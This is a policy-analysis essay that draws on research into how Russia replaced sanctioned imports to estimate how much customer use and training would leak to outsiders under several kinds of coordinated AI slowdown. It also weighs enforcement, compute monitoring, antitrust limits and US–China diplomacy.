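One way around the sanctions was to buy European goods through another country. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) looks for this trade in exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia and can send goods on with few checks. The 2024 version, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, describes the method in detail. The method uses monthly export records from January 2017 to December 2023, covering more than 5,000 product types. By the end of 2022, EU sanctions covered all or part of 2,182 of them.

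Higher exports to Kazakhstan alone wouldn't prove much, because Kazakhs might have been buying more. The economists therefore combined three comparisons: before and after the sanctions, the three neighbours against the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods against other goods.

Suppose that EU exports of unsanctioned goods to Kazakhstan rise by 50% while exports of sanctioned goods double. Exports of sanctioned goods have then risen 33% relative to unsanctioned goods (2 divided by 1.5). If they also rose 5% relative to other goods in the rest of the world, perhaps because demand for electronics was rising everywhere, the excess falls to 27%. That remaining 27% is a sign that goods are being sent on to Russia.

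In the real data, the excess was about 25% to 45%, depending on the type of good. Exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods had moved in parallel before March 2022, which makes other explanations less likely.

The excess doesn't show how much trade Russia recovered, so Chupilkin and colleagues also measured the increase in dollars. Western exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose about $5 billion above their 2017–21 level, which was less than 10% of the fall in direct exports from the EU and UK to Russia.

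About half of this extra trade apparently never reached its stated destination. A lorry from Germany to Kyrgyzstan can cross Russia on the way, and many seem to have unloaded there. Before the war, the imports of one type of vehicle part that Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded from the EU and UK were worth 89% to 110% of the exports that the EU and UK recorded sending them, but this fell to 30% in 2022.

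The average is low, but products differed widely. For more than 450 product types, extra exports to the three neighbours made up for over half of what Russia had lost. The figure was 45% for cars with large engines, about 60% for printers and well over 100% for laptops. These figures exclude any smuggling undetected by customs. They include some legal trade, because the sanctions covered many product types only in part.

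### How much of the lost trade came back

The three neighbours were a minor route, and Russia replaced far more through China, Turkey and other countries that had not joined the sanctions. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) measured all the routes together using Russian customs records.

Their monthly totals give a rough leakage rate. Russia's imports from the sanctioning countries fell from around $15 billion to just over $5 billion in March 2022. Its imports from all other countries also fell at first, but eventually rose from $12 billion before the war to about $15 billion. This $3 billion gain offset about 30% of the $10 billion loss, which is the leakage rate. The figure covers all goods, sanctioned or not, and part of the loss came from Western companies that chose to leave Russia.

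Egorov and colleagues used unsanctioned trade to estimate how much of the sanctioned goods Russia would have imported without sanctions. Direct imports of these goods were 55% below that estimate on average, while total imports of the same products from all countries were 27% below it. They conclude that replacements made up for about half of the loss. This share is higher than 30% mainly because it describes the average sanctioned product, not Russia's whole import bill.

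Replacement seems to have gone further for the goods that Russia's arms industry needed most, although the estimates conflict. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks 50 types of components and machines that Western governments consider critical to weapons production. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that Russia's imports of these goods fell to well under half their earlier level right after the invasion, then partly recovered from late 2022 as China sold more. The next edition (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) finds that the total value of these imports stayed down by more than 50% for an extended period. China's share of them rose from 25–30% to 75–85%.

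However, KSE Institute's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) reported that Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also finds that imports of sensitive goods largely recovered within a year. The 2026 trackers rely on exporting countries' reports, which Risinger and colleagues warn undercount the trade.

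Egorov and colleagues found that Russia's imports of a narrow list of critical weapons components did not fall significantly and may even have risen. The sanctions clearly didn't cut off the supply, though Russia may still have been short of these components, because a country expanding its arms production would have wanted many more.

### What Russia got in place of the banned goods

A claim that Russia replaced its Western imports could mean that firms got the same product by a longer route, a similar product made in another country, or an inferior one made in Russia.

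The longer route was the most common. Russian customs records list both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it. Using these records, Egorov and colleagues found that rerouting accounted for almost all of the growth in sanctioned products arriving from friendly countries. Goods made in sanctioning countries accounted for about two-thirds of the growth. The buyer got the product it wanted but usually paid more. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the average price of goods that Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan sent to Russia rose by about 70%, though part of that increase came from a change in the mix of goods.

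Computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely, are the clearest example of substituting a similar product from another country. Before the war, Russia bought nearly all of them from countries that later imposed sanctions, including the world's best producers. It then turned to Chinese machines, and imports rose above their earlier level. By 2025, Russia was paying nearly 300% more than China's other customers, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock.

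The same tracker gives a premium of about 300% for all the military-use goods that Russia bought from China, but the sanctions didn't cause all of it. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities. Across all of Russia's suppliers, the premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. Chupilkin and colleagues found that, up to the end of 2023, China's prices to Russia rose only 10% to 15% more for sanctioned industrial and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) than for other goods.

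Studies also disagree about prices. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) finds that the prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Egorov and colleagues find no extra increase for sanctioned products. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) reports that Russia's import prices jumped by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022, although its new suppliers tended to be cheap ones. If a factory switches to a cheaper and worse part, the average price can stay the same while the buyer is worse off. Prices alone may therefore understate how much substitution hurts buyers.

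Turkish exporters also charged Russian customers more and increasingly demanded payment in advance, according to *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026).

Domestic replacements are harder to see in trade records, but company accounts show what happened to firms that needed them. Russian firms that had imported goods later placed under sanctions lost about 14% of their revenue relative to similar firms, and the loss was larger in science and technology. Egorov and colleagues found that domestic rail deliveries to these firms fell by 16%, whereas a switch to Russian parts should have raised them. Railways mostly carry heavy goods, so a switch to small Russian-made electronics would not show up in these data. Still, competitors didn't make up for the lost output, which suggests that many firms found no adequate replacement at home.

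### How long each phase took

| Period | Months after the invasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March to April 2022 | 1–2 | Imports from sanctioning countries fell by two-thirds; Chinese and Turkish exports to Russia also dipped |
| April to August 2022 | 2–6 | Routes through the neighbours opened and grew; Chinese and Turkish exports recovered |
| Late 2022 to early 2023 | 8–12 | Imports of military-use goods recovered, largely from China |
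| March to December 2023 | 13–22 | The excess exports to the neighbours slowly shrank after the EU restricted transit through Russia |
| December 2023 to September 2024 | 22–31 | The United States threatened foreign banks; some routes closed and others opened |

Russia adapted to sanctions quickly but only partially. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that new supply routes took two to four months to set up. Egorov and colleagues find that imports of each newly sanctioned product from friendly countries rose after one or two months. Direct imports kept falling, from 32% below the expected level in the second quarter of 2022 to 72% below it at the end of 2023. The rise in imports from friendly countries roughly offset this continued fall, so total imports of sanctioned products were still well below the expected level after 22 months.

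*Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov and colleagues, 2025) reports that trade in many products fell months before sanctions covered them, and so did trade in some products that no country ever sanctioned. Sellers were apparently leaving a market they expected to lose.

#### Pressure on banks and traders

In December 2023 President Biden authorised secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Secondary sanctions penalise companies in other countries for dealing with the target. A bank that lost access to the dollar system would lose far more than its Russian business was worth, so the threat could work without many penalties.

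Large Chinese banks began restricting payments from Russia. In March 2024, three months after the order, China's exports to Russia were nearly 16% lower than a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Despite Putin's Boasts, US Sanctions Threat Cuts Vital Chinese Exports to Russia* (2024). Russia's total imports fell less, by about 8% in the first eight months of the year, according to OSW's *Russia's weak spot* (2024).

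India shows how fast a single route can open and close. In 2023 Russia bought $1 million to $10 million of one group of electronic components and related equipment from India each month. By August 2024 monthly purchases had reached $137 million, second only to those from China. The US Treasury had reportedly warned India's banks in July, and in September the trade fell back to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the warning. But most of the growth in this trade came after the December order, so the general threat had not stopped a large new route from opening.

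CSIS examined whether such pressure reduced the total flow of sensitive goods. Turkish exports of these goods to Russia fell during 2023 and 2024 as the United States sanctioned more Turkish companies, while exports from India and later other countries rose. Total trade through these intermediaries declined, but the timing of the decline only loosely matched particular sanctions. CSIS concludes that each round of sanctions rerouted more trade than it stopped, while raising Russia's costs. The analysis compares trends, so it can't show how much Russia would have imported if the United States had not pressured the intermediaries.

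Differences between products provide better evidence that banks matter. Exporters of some goods usually rely on letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment and has to check who the buyer is. Chupilkin and colleagues found much less rerouting of these goods than of goods that normally need no guarantee.

The United States took 22 months to threaten the banks. If it took as long to put pressure on intermediaries during a two-year slowdown, only two months of the slowdown would remain when the pressure began.

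### What carries over to AI

Rerouting, the main way that Russia replaced banned goods, would mostly disappear in a joint AI slowdown. A German manufacturer that stops selling to Russia still sells the same product to Turkey, where a trader can buy it and send it on. If the members of a slowdown don't train or release a model, or stop offering it everywhere, resellers have nothing to sell. Rerouting would remain possible if only some countries restricted the model, as the unofficial resellers in China showed, or if someone stole the weights. The Russian leakage rates of 30% or 50% are therefore poor forecasts of leakage in a joint AI slowdown.

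The remaining factor, substitution, played a small part in Russia's case but could play a large one in AI. A country that wants to replace a German machine tool needs a factory that can build one, while AI models from outside the slowdown already exist.

Slowdowns also differ from sanctions in purpose. Sanctions are meant to deprive a particular buyer, so they fail whenever that buyer gets an equivalent part. A slowdown is meant to restrain developers who would otherwise be willing to sell. Customers lose access only as a side effect, so a customer who switches to a less hazardous model does little to defeat the slowdown.

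The price premiums seen under sanctions also don't apply to a coordinated AI slowdown. Russia paid high premiums because few sellers would deal with it. An AI customer who buys lawfully from a supplier outside the agreement doesn't need shell companies or a trader willing to take risks. Customers who move to Chinese models usually pay less than before, although a shortage of chips after a joint withdrawal could change that.

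Banks would also have no reason to refuse the payment unless governments made the substitute illegal or threatened its suppliers. Such threats would work better on some outsiders than others. *To Comply or Not to Comply* found that firms in neutral countries were more likely to comply with sanctions if they exported more to the sanctioning countries. Similarly, a cloud host with many American customers would have more to lose than one that sells only at home.

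Traders needed two to four months to set up new routes because they had to find suppliers, arrange payment and move goods across borders. Among AI users who can switch in minutes, the initial fall in use might hardly be visible. Organisations as cautious as the Pentagon might take closer to the time Russia's traders needed.

Three findings seem likely to hold despite these differences, because none of them depends on borders or smuggling. One is that an average leakage rate is a poor guide to any particular use. The neighbours replaced less than a tenth of Russia's lost trade overall, but nearly all of it for some products. The quality of AI substitutes also varies between tasks.

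Sanctions on Russia also show that a single large outsider can matter more than many small ones. Three small neighbours made little difference to Russia's total supply, while China came to provide three-quarters or more of Russia's military-use imports. In an AI slowdown, one developer with strong models and plenty of chips could take on far more of the displaced work than dozens of small hosts.

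The most worrying finding is that buyers with the strongest need kept their supply. Sanctions reduced ordinary industrial imports much more than imports of critical weapons components. If AI users behave the same way, a slowdown would mostly affect people who don't mind waiting, and would-be attackers would be among the most likely to find a replacement, though perhaps a weaker one.

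## Which slowdown rules would hold, and which would leak

A slowdown rule can hold even if some customers leave, as long as their leaving doesn't help outsiders build more dangerous models. The five kinds of rule in the table differ a great deal in how well they meet this condition.

| Rule | What customers would notice | Who would enforce it | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model does AI research | Nothing at first | Evaluators inside the company, later an agency | Almost none in use; outsiders' research may gain |
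| Delay before release | Nothing until an outsider launches something better | A testing agency | Some use, little investment |
| Withdrawal of a model in use | Broken software on the first day | The developer, under a government order | Use, and some investment |
| Training limit on American and allied developers | No new models from members, then better ones elsewhere | Democratic governments | Capability and investment, then use |
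| Training limit that also binds China | No better models anywhere | Both governments, checking each other | Hidden training and better methods |

The ranges below combine figures from different customers, markets and years, so they are more useful for ranking the rules than as forecasts.

### A wait before a new model may do AI research

A waiting period restricts only what a developer does internally with a new model. Nobody loses access to anything, so almost no use leaks at first.

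Customers would notice when subsequent models arrived late. Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay them by about two months. Testers have put the best open-weight models roughly two to eight months behind closed ones, so if outsiders kept up their pace, their lag would shrink to between zero and six months. At the low end, customers who want the best model would start to have a reason to switch.

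A more awkward leak comes from the members' own sales. In Anthropic's 14-day experiment, the wait binds only Anthropic. If a developer under such a rule releases a model on the day it finishes training, its own researchers must wait two weeks before using it to build the next one, but an engineer at a rival company can buy access and start immediately. Contract terms may forbid this, but a rival that already collects answers through fraudulent accounts won't be deterred by them. Amodei's proposed wording for the law doesn't specify whose use it covers. Lawmakers could apply the wait to every user, which would be hard to police abroad, or keep the model off sale until the wait ends, which would turn the rule into a release delay.

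Customers can't see whether a developer is keeping its promise, so enforcement depends on people inside the company. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could check, for example, which model wrote the code for a research project. Their hardest job would be deciding when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one, because a developer could make many small improvements that are each too small to be significant. Lifland reaches his figure of two months by assuming that every such improvement counts.

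### A delay before release

A delayed release affects a small part of demand. Fable 5, for example, made up 6% of the tokens that businesses on Ramp bought from Anthropic in July. Customers waiting for a model like that would keep using their current one, and many would stay with the same model family, as Claude Sonnet users did in 2025.

Lisk's student study allows a rough estimate of the leak. It found that customers switch about 15 times as readily between two closed models as between a closed and an open-weight one. Suppose, for simplicity, that members make all the American models and keep them closed, while outsiders make all the Chinese models and publish the weights. In August, American models handled about 30% of OpenRouter's tokens and Chinese models about 60%. If we assume the delayed models would have had 5 of the members' 30 points, the members' other models hold 25. Each of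 those 25 points attracts 15 times as much displaced use as an outsider's point, so the leakage rate is 60 / (60 + 15 × 25), or 14%. Lisk's confidence interval for the ratio, 10 to 49, gives a range of 5% to 19%.

Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than leading American ones, so outsiders would collect about 50 cents to $8 of every $100 that customers would have spent on the delayed models. But Lisk's data end in February 2026, before much of the Chinese models' growth. If the ratio has since fallen to 5, the leakage rate would be 32%.

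Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for its modest delays. Parekh notes that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced them. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a stock that had dipped below its offering price a week earlier, and investors might react very differently to a year-long delay.

A release rule is fairly easy to enforce because a company can't secretly sell a model to thousands of customers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory outside tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. The computing threshold is the weak point because it could miss a small model that is as dangerous as a large one. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4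 matches models three or four times its size.

### Withdrawing a model people already use

Leakage from a withdrawal depends mostly on whether older models stay on sale. If members withdraw only their newest models, as Anthropic did in June, customers can return to the previous version, and leakage should be near the range for a delayed release. It would probably be somewhat higher, because customers whose software has just broken need a replacement right away.

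If all the members withdrew all their models, customers who prefer closed models would have none to use. A low estimate of the leakage rate is 58%, the share of departing ChatGPT subscribers in the survey of chatbot users who would go to a competitor, though this is based on only 24 answers. A high estimate is 90%, the share of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 that went through models well below the best available, which were evidently good enough for that work. At these rates, outsiders would collect $6 to $36 of every $100 in lost sales.

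Leakage might be lower at first, because developers outside the slowdown would need chips to serve so many new customers, and cautious organisations would need months to approve a replacement. Both problems would have time to ease if the slowdown lasted a year.

The leakage rate could be lower or higher for risk than for use. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far as the best American models. If danger rose in proportion to the steps completed, the leakage rate for cyber risk would be 35% to 54%. But Kimi's weaker safeguards could make it more dangerous than the models it replaced.

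A complete withdrawal would therefore do the most harm to ordinary users, for a doubtful gain in safety. A short withdrawal of one model with a newly discovered flaw is much easier to defend, especially if the developer can say when the model will return.

### A training limit on American and allied developers only

A law has one clear advantage over a voluntary pact because it would also bind Meta. Chinese developers would be the main group it didn't cover.

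Customers would have no reason to leave until an outsider offered something better. If members stopped training and outsiders kept their usual pace, outsiders would catch up in 2 to 8 months. In Gan's model, a follower that runs out of ideas to copy takes twice as long, which would extend the range to 4 to 16 months. A limit that halved members' pace instead of stopping them would roughly double all these times. Chip shortages could delay outsiders further, but only while governments enforced the export controls.

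Customers who left members for outsiders would do little to help the outsiders catch up, because revenue from cheap models doesn't buy much computing power. Customers would leave in large numbers only after the outsiders had overtaken the members, and by then the limit would already have failed. Members would have to break the rule to win them back with a better model.

Developers might also move a training run or a team of researchers to a country outside the agreement. To prevent this, the law would have to cover a company's work everywhere and the chips it rents.

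### A training limit that binds China too

If China joined, customers would find no better model anywhere, and those who already use open-weight models could keep them, so leakage of use would be close to zero. The remaining danger is that somebody trains a better model in secret or finds a way to train one with less computing power.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless developers stop, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and limits further training of an existing model to 10^23. Training the leading models of 2023 had already taken more than 10^24 operations. Owners would also have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16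 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, an unregistered group of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, which is too slow to matter much. The 300 chips that some Chinese firms bought from smugglers would get there in a little over three months, but they would need more than 25 years for a run a hundred times larger, which the biggest developers had reached by 2025. Smugglers' customers could break the limit, but they couldn't come close to the frontier unless many of them pooled their chips or found much better methods.

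Better training methods are harder to restrict than computing power, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can find out what a few dozen researchers are working on. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that better methods were adding the equivalent of another threefold increase each year. If those rates still held and a treaty froze only computing power, progress would continue at about 42% of its earlier pace. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient.

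Even the part that involves chips needs tools that don't fully exist. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verification as nascent. The largest sites are easy to find, since a data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts. Inspectors would then have to tell whether a site is training models or serving customers. Training links thousands of chips with very fast connections, while serving customers needs much smaller groups, so a treaty could limit the connections between groups. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen logged jobs and check that the results match. Both methods could expose trade secrets, and military data centres would be the hardest to inspect.

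Countries outside the treaty would start with at most about 18% of the world's AI computing power, the share that went to neither China nor the United States, and American companies own much of that. These countries would probably matter more as places to hide chips than as rivals.

### The dispute over enforceability

President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with him. Amodei himself argued in his January essay that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies slowed down, and that he saw no way to enforce a deal with them. Semafor summarised the essay as a call for democracies to outpace autocracies, partly through chip export controls, while taking care to avoid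 catastrophe.

The evidence supports this argument against a long halt by democracies alone. Outsiders would probably catch up within about 16 months, and perhaps much sooner. Gan's model even counts against the waiting period, because a similar rule raised the worldwide probability of catastrophe when the leader had a rival six months behind. But followers slow down when they have less to copy, and a delay of a few weeks uses up only part of the lead. A training limit also still has a purpose after open-weight models are released, because nobody can recall those models but someone has to train any better one.

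Critics also disagree about what China would gain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in frontier models would produce military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If he is right, the members could tolerate outsiders closing more of the gap, though an uncontrolled AI would be dangerous whoever built it.

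By September, Amodei thought pacing could work if the leading developers kept a margin over China. He wrote that slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But testers put that lead at only two to eight months. Even if followers take twice as long to catch up once the leaders stop, members could gain a year only at the upper end of that range, and could not gain two.

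Part of Amodei's answer is to lengthen the lead by tightening controls on chips. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the three bills he supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The last would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Better enforcement would probably help, but the record so far suggests it would add only months to the lead.

Häggström thinks slowing down isn't enough and wants companies to stop even if nobody follows. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop rather than slow down a little. In Gan's model of three laboratories, one laboratory's restraint achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a common limit would, so most of the benefit of stopping alone would have to come from persuading others. The model doesn't include that effect, which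 could be large or nothing.

Lifland also favours an early pause, mainly to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. This position fits the estimates better than a permanent stop by one country, because it uses the lead to negotiate. But the pause would use up that lead quickly, and if negotiation failed, the members would have less time to be careful.

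Supporters can fairly object to using chip smuggling as evidence that a treaty would fail. The United States imposed the export controls on China and had to enforce them without help from the Chinese government, which had little reason to stop its own companies from evading them. Under a treaty, both governments would be looking for hidden chips, and each would fear that the other was cheating.

The harder problem for this group is getting a treaty at all. Leicht and Singer report that Beijing dismissed the September proposals as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position may change if its companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

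### Measures aimed at the leak

Governments could also try to reduce leakage directly by regulating cloud companies and routing services, which would probably reach the most customers for the least effort. A law could require these companies to check who their large customers are, report unusually large training jobs and stop serving listed models. In the help-desk example, the router could then no longer reach the outsider's model and would use the next one on its list.

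Customers could get around such a ban by running the model themselves or using a foreign host, and someone could rename a listed model so that a host didn't recognise it. The businesses least likely to do harm are the most likely to obey, and they could face long delays. DoorDash, for example, would need months to replace an embedded model. Identity checks would also bother small firms and people who have good reasons for privacy. Requiring checks only for customers who rent thousands of chips would spare nearly all of them and still catch large training runs.

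Limits on publishing model weights work best if they are in place before a model is published. A government could require tests first, or forbid publication above some level of capability, which would make the next generation of substitutes less capable. Neither rule would affect copies already in circulation or developers in countries without it. Hospitals and banks would lose access to newer models they could run without sending data to anyone, and safety researchers would lose access to newer models whose internals they could study.

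A limit on hosting is stricter because it can cover existing models. The MIRI threshold shows how low such a limit would have to be. A firm running one copy of Kimi K3 on 16 H100-class chips would be at the threshold, and a second copy would put it over. The US rule of November 2026 has a far higher threshold and would not cover such a firm.

Under a procurement ban, a government refuses to buy outsiders' models and can also bar its contractors from using them, as the House chairmen recommend for Chinese models. Contractors have a strong reason to comply, but a company without government work can ignore the ban. The ban would also deprive outsiders of little money for training, because many firms that run open-weight models pay the models' developers nothing. Contractors would have to pay higher model prices and cover the cost of new security reviews, and some might have to check every software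 supplier for a hidden Chinese model.

Monitoring large computing clusters would address the most important leak, training by outsiders. A handful of American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a government could begin with them. The companies would report where their chips are, who rents them and whether the work looks like training. Lifland would go further and cap the computing power that developers may spend on AI research. He prefers a cap to letting a model proceed once its developer has shown adequate safety, because regulators could check a number more easily than a contested judgement about risk.

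Monitoring would miss training spread across many small sites and progress that needs few chips. It would also collect commercially valuable information in one place. But it would place almost no burden on most customers, because they would never come near the threshold. If a government could choose only one of these measures, monitoring would be the best choice. Restrictions on ordinary use would burden far more people and do little to limit outsiders' training.

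### Antitrust limits on a pact between companies

American competition law makes a private slowdown pact risky, because an agreement to train fewer models looks like a limit on output. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge others by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

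By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A plaintiff can start building a case from public endorsements of the same idea, though they don't prove an agreement.

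AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. A company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still profit from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking of competitors.

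Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Companies could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge it. One expert doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

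Leakage makes this conflict worse. The harder it is for customers to move to outsiders, the more a pact can slow AI, but the more it can also harm competition and give a court reason to object. A law avoids most of the problem because each company is obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Companies can usually lobby for such a law together, and each can adopt a waiting period on its own, as Anthropic has done.

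### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to slow its development. On 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also reports plans to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Chinese government's statement is nearly identical, except that it refers to AI where the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

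In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened its chip controls. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

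None of this limits training, so customers and developers have nothing to evade yet. An incident channel could still help a later agreement. If a Chinese model did something dangerous and Beijing reported it, both governments would have evidence from a source neither could easily dismiss. But a country can choose what to report, and the channel gives the other side no right to inspect anything.

Britain has proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek it. The G20 includes the United States and China but not Malaysia or Singapore, where Chinese companies have rented many of their chips.

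The proposed topics don't include a limit on the speed of AI development. Disclosure and independent checks would make such a limit easier to verify later, if governments agreed on who does the checking and what the checkers may see. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain may enter the negotiations without binding rules of its own.
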